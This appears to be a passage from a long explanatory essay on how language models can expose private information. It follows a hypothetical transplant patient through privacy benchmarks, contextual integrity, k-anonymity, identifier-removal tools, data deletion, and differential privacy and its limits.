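| Model | Leaks, ordinary prompt | Leaks, privacy prompt | Clean, privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
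| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 14.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.1% | 22.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.4% | 30.3% | 47.9% |

These rates are higher than one should expect in ordinary use, because the scenarios had already made other models leak. They still show that models can disclose too much or too little. Opus 4.7 left out needed information more often with the privacy prompt than without it.

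Training on the human judgments helped small models. Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, an open model, leaked in 28.6% of scenarios after training, down from 56.1%, and its share of clean messages rose from 19.1% to 32.6%. The same model trained with Lan and colleagues' reward, which searches messages for listed strings, reached 21.9%. It leaked less than before, but largely by withholding information the task needed.

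Further training may undo such gains. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning, or additional training for a particular purpose, can damage a model's judgment about privacy even when the purpose is harmless. For instance, a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may mention a user's inheritance dispute in a visa application.

Most of these tests also differ from Vale's problem. They involve an agent that works for a user, holds that user's files and must not tell outsiders too much, whereas in Vale's case the user is the outsider. Some of PrivacyAlign's scenarios do involve third parties, and *IDP-Bench* (2026) concentrates on information that concerns several people at once. But a model may learn to keep its user's salary out of an email without learning to withhold a stranger's medical history from that user.

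### Missing norms and unseen askers

The theory depends on norms, and for new technology there may be none. PrivaCI's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* calls this case a lacuna and distinguishes it from conformance and breach. When Vale began posting, kidney patients had no settled expectations about language models. They may disagree now, since one patient may be glad that her experience reaches others through an assistant and another may feel that the company took hers.

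Nissenbaum has a partial answer. She once described the second step as a comparison between an old practice and a new one, but came to think the comparison was unnecessary. An analyst can map the new flow and assess it directly against interests, values and the purposes of the setting. This works well for the question about Vale's transplant, where all three support the same conclusion. It works less well for training on the forum, because patients could reasonably disagree about whether a model that gives better medical advice serves the forum's purpose or exploits the forum.

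She also answers the charge that established norms merely suit the powerful. She presumes in favour of these norms because she hopes they represent a settled compromise between interests. Where they don't, she expects the second step to expose it. That depends on people carrying out the analysis carefully, and a company judging its own product has a motive to stop early.

The more practical difficulty for an assistant is that it usually doesn't know two of the five parameters, the asker's role and the conditions that govern the answer. Leaving out any parameter makes the analysis inconclusive. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* argues that such judgments need information from outside the text of a conversation, whether a person or a computer makes them. The five parameters also omit purpose. Nissenbaum has become inclined to add "use" as a sixth, partly because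 a company can acquire data by buying the firm that holds it, even where the two could not have exchanged the data as separate companies.

One reply is to treat the recipient as "anyone who asks", which is accurate for an assistant open to the public. No ordinary norm lets anyone who asks learn a named nurse's medical history, so the assistant can refuse without working out who the manager is. By the same reasoning, it can say where she works. Her address is harder, because an old friend and a stalker may type the same words, and a stalker who has to give a reason can claim to be a friend. The problem is smaller inside an organisation. A hospital's own assistant can check whether its user is a doctor or a receptionist, and Nissenbaum accepts that designers may fix some parameters in advance in such closed settings.

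Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, object to how researchers have used the theory. They checked nine works against four of the theory's principles. Seven of the nine described flows with all five parameters. Only one, CI-Bench, treated privacy as appropriate flow, while the rest relied on older ideas such as keeping sensitive data from leaking. None tested flows against actual norms, and none carried out or mentioned the second step.

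The nine works used laws or people's stated preferences in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reject both substitutes. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate her privacy. Patients may dislike having their doctors report an infection, although the reporting serves public health. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also criticise the experiments because none of the nine controlled for the wording of questions or the order of options, and changing either can change a model's answers.

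They think a benchmark can still usefully measure whether models follow a law or match people's preferences, as long as its makers don't describe the result as contextual integrity. Tamber and colleagues, by contrast, regard human judgments as part of what defines a privacy violation, so they would see less difference between the results of a well-run survey and a norm.

Both positions are partly right about Vale's forum. Paid participants who read a story about a stranger can recognise a crude leak, and 78% agreement is enough to train on. But these participants are a poor guide to what kidney patients owe one another. To find that out, a developer would have to ask the patients and the forum's moderators, and the questions would have to include what they would stop writing if an assistant could repeat it. None of the training methods so far includes a reward for that.

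## The view that identifiers should be removed before training

The third view is that developers should remove whatever identifies particular people from the training text and keep everything else. OpenAI describes the aim as models that "learn about the world, not about private individuals". Nobody can extract a name that a model never saw, however they word the request, so the developer would not have to judge each answer about Dorrit Vale or guess who is asking. But it is hard to work out which words identify a person. Researchers who publish tables of records faced this problem long before anyone trained a language model, and their solution depends on something that forum posts lack.

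### Hiding in a group of k

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, took the names off the medical records of about 135,000 people, gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, then bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars. Both files contained ZIP codes (American postal codes), birth dates and sex, and the voter list also contained names. According to *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002), six people on the voter list had the birth date of the governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code, so anyone with both files could pick out his medical record.

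Weld was not unusual. Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that 87% of Americans, 216 million out of 248 million, were probably unique in their combination of ZIP code, birth date and sex. Golle repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. He could only guess at why his result differed from Sweeney's, because he lacked the details of her method. The full 1990 census tables were not arranged by ZIP code, and the smaller sample arranged by ZIP code grouped ages in five-year bands.

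Golle's own method is easy to follow. The census counts the people of each sex and age in every ZIP code, and he assumed that births fall evenly across the year. If *n* women in a ZIP code were born in the same year, the chance that a given woman shares her birthday with none of the others is

(364/365)^(n−1)

For a group of 200, the median size for people under 50, the chance is about 58%. Lower Tansy, with 9,000 people, has perhaps 56 women of each age, so the chance there is about 86%. But when Golle used the year of birth instead of the full date, only 0.2% of Americans were unique. A publisher can therefore protect nearly everyone from this kind of matching by giving only the year of birth.

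Sweeney turned this into a general rule. The publisher first works out which columns are quasi-identifiers. The table has k-anonymity if each row has the same values in those columns as at least *k* − 1 other rows. Suppose a hospital near Lower Tansy wants to release six records, and Vale, who is 43, is in the second row.

| Age | Town | Job | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Lower Tansy | teacher | kidney transplant |
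| 43 | Lower Tansy | nurse | kidney transplant |
| 48 | Upper Tansy | driver | kidney transplant |
| 52 | Lower Tansy | shopkeeper | diabetes |
| 55 | Upper Tansy | nurse | asthma |
| 59 | Upper Tansy | farmer | diabetes |

Age, town and job are the quasi-identifiers. Every row has a different combination, so *k* is 1. Rounding the ages to decades doesn't help by itself, because the rows still differ in town and job. The hospital also has to merge the two towns into one district and delete the jobs. This leaves two groups of three matching rows, so *k* is 3.

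| Age | Area | Job | Conditions in the three rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | Tansy district | deleted | kidney transplant, kidney transplant, kidney transplant |
| 50–59 | Tansy district | deleted | diabetes, asthma, diabetes |

### When the whole group shares the secret

Vale's manager knows her age and that she was a patient at the hospital. He can't tell which of the three rows in the upper group is hers, but all three patients had a transplant, so he learns that she did too. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a homogeneity attack in *ℓ-Diversity* and estimate how often it would succeed. If 60,000 records are divided into groups of five, and three conditions are equally common, the chance that all five people in a group have the same condition is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. This would happen in about 148 of the 12,000 groups, exposing about 740 people whose records satisfy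 k-anonymity with *k* at 5.

Their remedy, ℓ-diversity, also requires each group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values in the sensitive column. The hospital could meet the simplest version, with ℓ at 3, by merging its two groups into one that covers ages 40 to 59 and includes all three conditions. But half the rows would still be transplants, so the manager could guess transplant and be right half the time. Stricter versions therefore also limit how common any one value may be.

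Someone may know things that are not in any table. If the manager knows that Vale has neither diabetes nor asthma, he can rule those rows out and again infer the transplant. With a higher ℓ, he would have to rule out more conditions, but the groups usually have to be larger and vaguer. In the example, researchers can no longer compare patients in their forties with patients in their fifties.

### Why free text has no columns

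Sweeney's rule assumes that the publisher can tell which columns outsiders might use for matching. She acknowledged that if the publisher misjudges this, people will be easier to identify than the published table suggests. A forum thread has no columns, and any remark might turn out to be a quasi-identifier. Suppose 40,000 people in Vale's country live with a transplanted kidney. The table adds Vale's remarks one at a time, with invented but plausible figures for the share of people each one fits.

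| What borrowed_bean mentions | Share of the remaining patients it fits | Patients left |
|---|---|---|
| She has a transplanted kidney | | 40,000 |
| She is a nurse | 1 in 100 | 400 |
| She works nights | 1 in 4 | 100 |
| She lives in a small town | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| She had the operation the year she joined the forum | 1 in 10 | 1 |

None of these details is a direct identifier. Deleting the remark about the town would bring the group back up to ten, until another remark, about a side effect or a local bus strike, reduced it again. If an editor changed "went back to night shifts" to "went back to work", the thread would lose the advice other patients came for.

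Software also can't rely on a fixed list of phrases. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) observe in *A False Sense of Privacy* that people can put the same information in many ways, which makes it hard to define a consistent set of quasi-identifiers for text. Vale might write that she is "back on nights" or that she sleeps through the day again. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* goes further and argues that nobody can write a specification for removing private information from free text, because deciding what to remove requires outside information. That information also changes. When the clinic added Vale to its staff page, her old posts became easier to link to her, although nobody had edited them.

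### How software removes identifiers

The method that takes the least computation is pattern matching, in which software searches for strings of a fixed shape, such as characters on either side of an @ sign. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, explain that developers who filter web-scale text mostly rely on it because neural network methods are too slow. They wrote improved patterns and ran them over the Pile, an open training dataset of 383 billion tokens. From a sample checked by hand, they estimated that 12.6 million of the 16.4 million apparent email addresses were real, but only 278,000 of the 1.28 million apparent American phone numbers without a country code. One false match was 2147483647, the largest number that a common type of variable can hold. It resembles a phone number because it has ten digits and begins with the area code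 for Dallas.

These figures measure precision, the share of a detector's guesses that are right. Subramani and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of real addresses and numbers that the detector finds, because someone would have had to read whole documents to find the ones it missed.

In named-entity detection, a trained model labels words as people, places, dates and so on, and software then masks them. Microsoft's Presidio and Azure tools combine this with pattern matching. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly released a detector called Privacy Filter in April 2026. It uses context to label spans of text in eight categories: private people, their addresses, emails, phone numbers, web links and dates, plus account numbers and secrets such as passwords. On a corrected version of a standard test, its precision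 was 96.79% and its recall 98.08%. But no category covers a person's job, illness or the size of their town, so the filter would leave the kidney thread almost unchanged. OpenAI warns that the filter "is not an anonymization tool".

High recall can also mislead. Testers often score tools against passages that people have marked by hand, as in the Text Anonymization Benchmark, a set of court cases described in *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025). *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and are 25 now. A tool that deletes only one remark scores 50%, though anyone can still work out the writer's age from the other.

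Consistent substitution replaces every occurrence of an identifier with the same invented one. If a thread mentions a surgeon called Okafor twelve times, all twelve become, say, Lindqvist. A model can then still learn who operated and who did the check-ups, which identical blanks would hide. A real name that the software missed is also harder to spot among invented ones. But if there is a real surgeon called Lindqvist, the model would learn false statements about her. The method also does little for Vale. If borrowed_bean gets the same new username in every thread, her remarks stay linked and can still identify her. Giving her a new username in each thread would separate them, but then nobody could learn how one patient fared over several years.

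The most thorough method is to have a language model rewrite the text. Staab and colleagues use two models. One predicts the writer's age, sex, location, occupation and four other attributes, and identifies the words that reveal them. The other rewrites those words. The process repeats until the predictions fail or a set number of rounds is reached. Vale's sentence might become "Six months after the operation I went back to a tiring job with irregular hours."

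The test used comments from 426 Reddit users, with GPT-4 making the final guesses. GPT-4 was right about 86.7% of the attributes in the original comments and 66.3% after Azure had masked them. Three rounds of rewriting reduced this to 45.3%, and five rounds to 41.6%. The method worked best on the most revealing details. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the writer's city in 1.3% of cases but the country in 46.1%. Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes, such as assuming that anyone who discusses lipstick is a woman. Rewriting can hardly prevent such guesses without changing what the comment is about.

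### How many people the tools would protect

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve tools by whether the people in a text could still be identified. The researchers took combinations of traits from American census data and added invented names and contact details. GPT-4.1 then wrote appointments, meetings and chatbot conversations around 100 such people. After each tool had processed the texts, GPT-4.1 tried to recover the traits. A person counted as re-identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, or enough quasi-identifiers to narrow the possible matches to an estimated fewer than five Americans. The table gives some of the results, including those for Staab and colleagues' repeated rewriting, which Krčo and colleagues tested separately.

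| Tool | Details stated plainly | Details in unusual forms | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a masking prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Repeated rewriting, given the right list of traits | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Repeated rewriting, given a third of the list | 44% | 64% | 22% |

These rates are higher than one should expect for ordinary people, because Krčo and colleagues picked combinations of traits that nearly always single someone out. Azure did well partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. The last two rows matter most for the kidney forum. Repeated rewriting protects almost everyone when the models are given a full list of details to look for, but it does no better than ordinary masking when the list is short. Sweeney's publisher likewise had to know which columns could identify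 people, and nobody has a full list of the identifying details in a forum.

The low figures for implied details offer little reassurance, because GPT-4.1 often failed to infer these details even from untouched text, and attackers now have better models. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) finds that masked text becomes much easier to trace as the attacking model improves, and that a single rewrite gives only limited protection. Its method, AURA, tests each rewrite by trying to re-identify the person and then revises it. After AURA's rewrites, attackers identified between 0 and 7 of 53 targets, and the text kept 72.0–76.1% of its content by the paper's measure. AURA has no formal guarantee, and a stronger attacker might identify more people.

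### What developers do to their training text

OpenAI reports that it leaves out sites that mainly collect personal data, such as people-search sites, and removes duplicate passages, which models are more likely to memorise. It then uses Privacy Filter to mask personal details in the remaining text. It also increasingly trains its models on synthetic text, which other models have written.

Even a very good filter misses many identifiers at this scale. The Pile contains an estimated 12.6 million email addresses. A filter with 98.08% recall would leave about 240,000 of them, if it did as well on email addresses as on other details. OpenAI's training data is larger than the Pile, though removing people-search sites and duplicates first should reduce the number left.

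Open-data projects publish more about how they handle personal information, and the results are mixed. According to Subramani and colleagues, most curators of pre-training datasets have ignored personal information, and the rest have generally used patterns to find it. The makers of ROOTS, the dataset behind the open model BLOOM, used an early set of these patterns. Dolma, the dataset for the OLMo models, was filtered with a later set called WIMBD. When Subramani and colleagues checked WIMBD's matches in the Pile, hardly any of the supposed phone numbers were real. WIMBD also could not recognise numbers that began with the American country code. A project can therefore truthfully report that it filtered phone numbers even though it altered harmless digits and left many real numbers in place.

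### What the model loses

A filter that removed every name would also remove much of what people want an assistant to know. "William Weld was governor of Massachusetts" would no longer identify the governor or the state. Developers therefore have to separate public figures from private individuals, and OpenAI says that its filter can tell a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. But Vale's name belongs on the staff page and should not appear next to her diagnosis, and a filter has to decide whether to remove it based only on the passage being processed.

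A filter can easily mask text that should stay. In OpenAI's own demonstration, the filter masks the date of a product launch and the number of a project file, neither of which is about anyone's private life. A precision of 96.79% means that about three in every hundred masked passages should have stayed. Losing a few sentences about a president would do no harm, since thousands of others give the same facts. But a local councillor or a little-known chemist may appear on only a handful of pages, so a few wrong deletions could remove everything a model would have learned about them.

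Researchers have measured part of this loss by removing names from the prompts given to trained models. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the drop in performance varied widely between tests. It was largest on RGB, which tests whether a model can combine and use retrieved documents, because a model cannot match a question to a document when the names are missing from both. Performance improved on one task, possibly because names had been leading models to recall false facts. Stronger models seemed to lose more than weaker ones. These results cover only names missing from prompts, and a model trained without names could do worse because it would not have learned facts linked to those names.

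There may be a way to train on names without teaching a model to produce them. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) tests it on BERT models, small models that learn by filling in blanked-out words. Names and other identifiers stay in the text as context, but the model is never trained to fill them in. Removing direct identifiers from the context made the models less useful, whereas this method kept utility high and scored about 0.99 out of 1 for privacy. A developer could try something similar with an assistant by not updating the weights when the next token is part of a private name. The developer would still need a filter to find those names, and the model would still learn from the remarks around them.

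Rewriting comments to protect privacy loses some of their meaning. Staab and colleagues asked 50 people to compare rewritten comments with ones that Azure had masked. On a scale from 0 to 1, the participants gave the rewritten comments 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, against 0.38 and 0.47 for Azure's. More rounds of rewriting increased privacy but lowered the score for meaning, from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three. Each round with GPT-4 cost up to 3.5 cents per comment, which would be up to $35 million for a billion comments, though open models were cheaper and nearly as good.

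Xin and colleagues measured how much someone who already knows a little about a patient could still learn from cleaned text. They cleaned patient descriptions from American medical licensing questions in several ways. An attacker with three reworded facts about a patient then searched the cleaned descriptions for the best match, and a model checked how much of the original information the match contained. To measure usefulness, they had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answer the exam questions from the cleaned descriptions.

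| Treatment of the description | Original information still recoverable | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 69% |
| Azure masking | 74% | 67% |
| One rewrite and a paraphrase | 67% | 67% |
| Staab and colleagues' repeated rewriting | 47% | 62% |
| Description deleted | | 44% |

The 74% for Azure is the source of the phrase "a false sense of privacy", but the figure should be interpreted with care. The method counts every fact equally, so a cough that nobody could trace to a patient counts as much as an age. A medical description that kept none of its information would be useless, and even the untouched text scores only 85%, because the attacker sometimes finds the wrong record and the scoring is imperfect. A more informative measure is how often the attacker found the right record, which was 92% for untouched descriptions, 79% after Azure's masking and 54% after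 repeated rewriting. But rewriting also lost seven of the 25 percentage points that the descriptions had added to the exam score.

Synthetic text is not necessarily safer. Xin and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on the descriptions and had it write new ones, but the attacker could still recover 48% of the original information. The attacker recovered 17% from synthetic versions of real conversations with ChatGPT. The difference may be because GPT-2 wrote each medical description to fit a particular exam question and answer, but had no such guidance for the conversations.

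All these experiments test the cleaned text. A model trained on that text would memorise only some of it, so a stranger who can only ask the model questions would learn less than one who has the text.

### When removing one person's data exposes another's

Removing some people's details can also lead a model to reveal the details of people who remain in the data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted email addresses from the collapsed energy company Enron into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned a large version of GPT-2 on the result. They prompted the model with 25,000 short snippets of web text and recorded every training address it produced. Then they deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the prompts. The new model did not produce the deleted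 addresses, but it produced others that the first had not. Addresses stopped appearing only after four rounds of deleting and retraining.

Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also led the retrained model to reveal new ones. Retraining always involves some chance, so Borkar and colleagues trained five more models without deleting anything. In every comparison, the models trained after a deletion revealed more new addresses than these five did. The first model had already come close to memorising the newly exposed addresses, giving them a higher probability than addresses that were never revealed. If Vale's clinic listed her email address on its staff page, removing a colleague's address at his request could in principle cause the model to reveal hers.

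A second experiment supports removing addresses, though the first might seem to count against it. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses. The model trained on only the first tenth produced 5 of them, while the model trained on all the addresses produced 39 from that same tenth. So each person's address was at more risk when the data contained more of other people's. These counts came from choosing at random among likely tokens. When the models always chose the most likely token, the count rose only from 3 to 4.

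Some addresses could not be extracted soon after the model trained on them, but could be later, after it trained on other text. Similar names seem to explain much of this. In one example, the address of one McCarthy became extractable after the model trained on another McCarthy's. Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses like this. When they removed the later passages that overlapped with those names and trained again, all but 10 stopped appearing.

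The results support filtering a whole dataset before training over deleting people's details one at a time on request. Subramani and colleagues draw a similar lesson, that better filtering also protects people whose details the filter misses. The evidence is narrow because it covers only email addresses, comes from fine-tuning fairly small models, and includes few exposed addresses. Still, a developer that grants a request has to test the new model for other people's details as well as the requester's, because the new model may expose details that the old one didn't.

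## The view that training should limit what any one text can teach

Filters miss details, and deleting one person's address can lead a retrained model to reveal someone else's. To try to avoid both problems, people who hold the fourth view want developers to limit how much any one text can change the finished model, whether the text is a soup recipe or Dorrit Vale's account of her transplant. Developers would then not have to decide which words are private. Supporters of this view propose differential privacy, a mathematical definition of such a limit that Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published in 2006.

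### What the definition guarantees

Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset that includes one of Vale's posts, and then trains another on the same dataset without it. Training involves chance, so either dataset could lead to many different models. Training is differentially private if every outcome is almost as likely without the post as with it. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, state the condition roughly like this:

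Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

- A is the training algorithm, including its random choices.
- D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one record. The developer decides what counts as a record, and this choice is called the unit of privacy. It could be a stretch of text, a document or everything one person wrote.
- O is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would mention a transplant when someone asks about borrowed_bean.
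- ε (epsilon), the privacy budget, controls how far apart the two probabilities may be. A smaller ε means stronger protection.
- δ (delta) is a small allowance for breaking that limit. A program that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, so developers usually set δ near or below one divided by the number of records.

If ε is 2 and one ignores δ, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that the developer trained on Vale's post. Studying the model, however closely, can raise those odds to at most 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%. The same factor limits the model's output. If models trained without the post would mention borrowed_bean's transplant in one answer in a million, models trained with it would do so in at most 7.4 in a million.

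The protection weakens quickly as ε grows:

| ε | Largest factor by which the odds can rise | A 1% suspicion becomes at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 96.8% |
| 20 | 485 million | over 99.9999% |

Unlike k-anonymity, differential privacy doesn't require a publisher to guess what outsiders already know, because its condition covers every pair of datasets and every result. According to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), nothing that people later do with the model can weaken the guarantee unless they go back to the training data. If a developer runs several computations on the same data, the privacy losses also accumulate in a way that software can track. The definition also limits the side effects of deletion that Borkar and colleagues found. Removing a colleague's record could make a model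 more likely to reveal Vale's email address, but only by the factor that ε allows.

### How private training works

In ordinary training, the program averages the changes that a batch of texts would make to the weights and applies the result. The usual private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), processes each text's change separately before combining them.

1. The program computes a gradient for each text in the batch. This is a list with one number per weight, showing which way to move that weight to make the text more likely.
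2. It clips the gradients. If the overall length of a gradient exceeds a cap, the program shrinks it to the cap. Say the cap is 1 and Vale's post, with its unusual mix of details, has a gradient of length 40. The program divides every number in it by 40. A bland post with a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds a random number to each entry of the total, divides by the batch size and updates the weights.
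4. It keeps accounts. Every update reveals a little about the texts behind it, so software calculates the total over the whole run. In practice the developer picks ε, δ and the number of updates first, and the software works out how much noise they require.

The third step comes to this:

update = (sum of clipped gradients + noise) ÷ batch size

The cap makes the guarantee possible because it limits how much any one text can contribute, which determines how much noise is needed to hide it. Large batches keep the model useful because the noise doesn't grow with the batch, so a pattern that thousands of texts share can still outweigh it. The program also picks each batch at random, so an observer can't tell which updates used Vale's post, and the accounting software allows for this when it sets the noise.

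### VaultGemma and the cost of the guarantee

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, an open model with one billion weights. Google trained it privately from the start on the 13 trillion tokens it had used for an ordinary model, Gemma 2 (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, *VaultGemma*, 2025). Training took 100,000 updates, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The noise on each weight had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the cap. The resulting guarantee, ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (about one in nine billion), applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

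The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

| Model | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
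| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

In *VaultGemma*, the blog post announcing the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put private training about five years behind ordinary training. The gap is widest on TriviaQA, where a model has to recall particular facts.

Google's researchers planned the training using scaling laws, which predict how well a model will do from its size, data and computation. They used these laws to work out how much computation a private model with one billion weights needed, and how to divide it among batch size, sequence length and number of updates. To find the private version of the laws, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models with between 4.5 million and 778 million weights at 18 levels of noise, and fitted curves to the results. For a given amount of computation, the best private model was usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10²² operations,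 the best private model had about 100 million weights, compared with 10 billion for the ordinary one. The rest of the computation goes into larger batches and more text. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight, whereas private training with ε between 1 and 10 typically needed 1,000 to 100,000.

More computation eventually stops helping unless the developer also gets more data or accepts a larger ε. With data from 100 million people and ε at 1, the improvement levelled off at a model with 114 million weights, about the size of the smallest GPT-2. McKenna and colleagues suggest that training a billion-weight model well could take data from a billion people, at a "generous" ε of about 10. VaultGemma reached that size with a stricter ε partly because its privacy unit is a sequence rather than a person, and its 13 trillion tokens would fill nearly 13 billion sequences.

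No larger model with private pre-training seems to have appeared since. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has used the software it describes to pre-train VaultGemma and to fine-tune models with several billion weights. In a June conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of private training at production scale before turning to fine-tuning.

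Private training can also make a model say more false things. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia with software. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predated all of those articles. The likely reason, which the researchers found in models they had fine-tuned privately, is that the noise spread probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

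They also trained a small GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, such as the capitals of made-up places, to see how often a fact had to appear before the model learned it. Without noise, one appearance in each pass through the data was enough. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. These thresholds don't carry over to web-scale training, because noise does far more damage with such a tiny dataset, and VaultGemma evidently did learn some trivia. But the experiment illustrates a drawback of differential privacy, which hides all rare facts alike, whether they are a little-known chemist's discovery or a patient's diagnosis.

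### When a fact appears in ten sequences

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million samples and compared each continuation with the next 50 tokens of the sample. No continuation matched, even when they allowed up to 10% of the tokens to differ. Every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had reproduced some of its training text.

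In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi thought this test had mostly covered passages that appear only once, which models seldom memorise anyway. They used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, the open dataset in which Subramani and colleagues counted email addresses. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five tries per passage, the figures were 9.8% and 13.6%. They also asked VaultGemma for contact details using common first names, and two of 200 answers contained details that matched a real person. They could not tell whether the model had memorised these details, because Google has not released the training data.

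Google's guarantee treats each copy of a text as a separate record, so the 7.6% does not contradict it. Google's researchers sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times in the worst case but fewer than three times for most sources. They also cut long documents into several sequences. Both practices spread one person's information over more records.

If a single record has a guarantee of ε, *k* records together have a guarantee of *k* × ε. Suppose borrowed_bean's transplant appears in ten sequences, some from her own posts and some from replies that quote her. If ε is 2 for each, it is 20 for all ten. The factor of 7.4 becomes 485 million, so an answer that would otherwise appear once in a million times could now appear every time. The allowance δ also grows, from one in nine billion to about one in 120. A model may still never mention the transplant, but the guarantee no longer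 gives Vale any reason to expect that.

### Secrets without borders or owners

The critics think no choice of record, however large, will fix this for language. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues argue that differential privacy protects a secret only if the secret fits inside one record. That condition holds for a table in which each patient has a row, and mostly holds for someone's search history, but they think it rarely holds for conversation.

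Their main example is a woman, Alice, who texts her friend Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her who will have custody of the children, and later tells Charlie about the divorce. If a developer removes everything Alice wrote, Bob's messages still reveal the divorce. Removing the whole conversation between Alice and Bob isn't enough either, because Bob's conversation with Charlie, which Alice took no part in, remains. It is also unclear which messages count as revealing the secret, since the question about custody never mentions a divorce, and neither would a remark a year later that Alice is single.

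A secret may also have no single owner. Brown and colleagues found an email in which an Enron employee gave his wife's social security number to a colleague. She wrote nothing in that dataset, so there is no record of hers for a guarantee covering each author's text to protect. Vale is in the same position on her clinic's staff page, and would be in any thread where a former patient complained about her.

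The number of people who know a fact is a poor guide to how sensitive it is. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, leaked records of offshore companies that more than 300 journalists discussed for a year before publishing anything. Similarly, fifty regular members of the kidney forum may know about borrowed_bean's transplant, and she would still not want her manager to know. These examples count against an argument a defender might make, that protection can reasonably fade as more people repeat a fact because it is no longer much of a secret.

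According to Brown and colleagues, people want each secret protected, however many texts it appears in. But a developer would then have to find every passage that bears on the secret. Differential privacy was attractive because it seemed to make that search unnecessary. Brown and colleagues accept that training with differential privacy is better for people than ordinary training, but they object to calling it a guarantee of privacy. They would prefer that developers train only on text that its writers intended for the general public.

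An early experiment supported their argument. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on European human rights judgments, Enron emails and reviews of health clinics, with and without differential privacy. The privacy guarantee covered single sentences, with ε at 8. They then generated about four million tokens from each model and counted the names that had been in its training data. They recovered 23% of the names from the largest ordinary model trained on the judgments and 3% from the private version. For the clinic reviews, the share fell less, from 13.6% to 6.5%.

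Much of the leakage was due to repetition in the training text. Ordinary models sometimes produced names that occurred only once, but models trained with differential privacy never did. Lukas and colleagues concluded that differential privacy hides who contributed a text, and only indirectly whom the text is about. If several people write that Jane Doe has cancer, each can deny having contributed, but the model may still repeat the diagnosis.

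### What defenders reply

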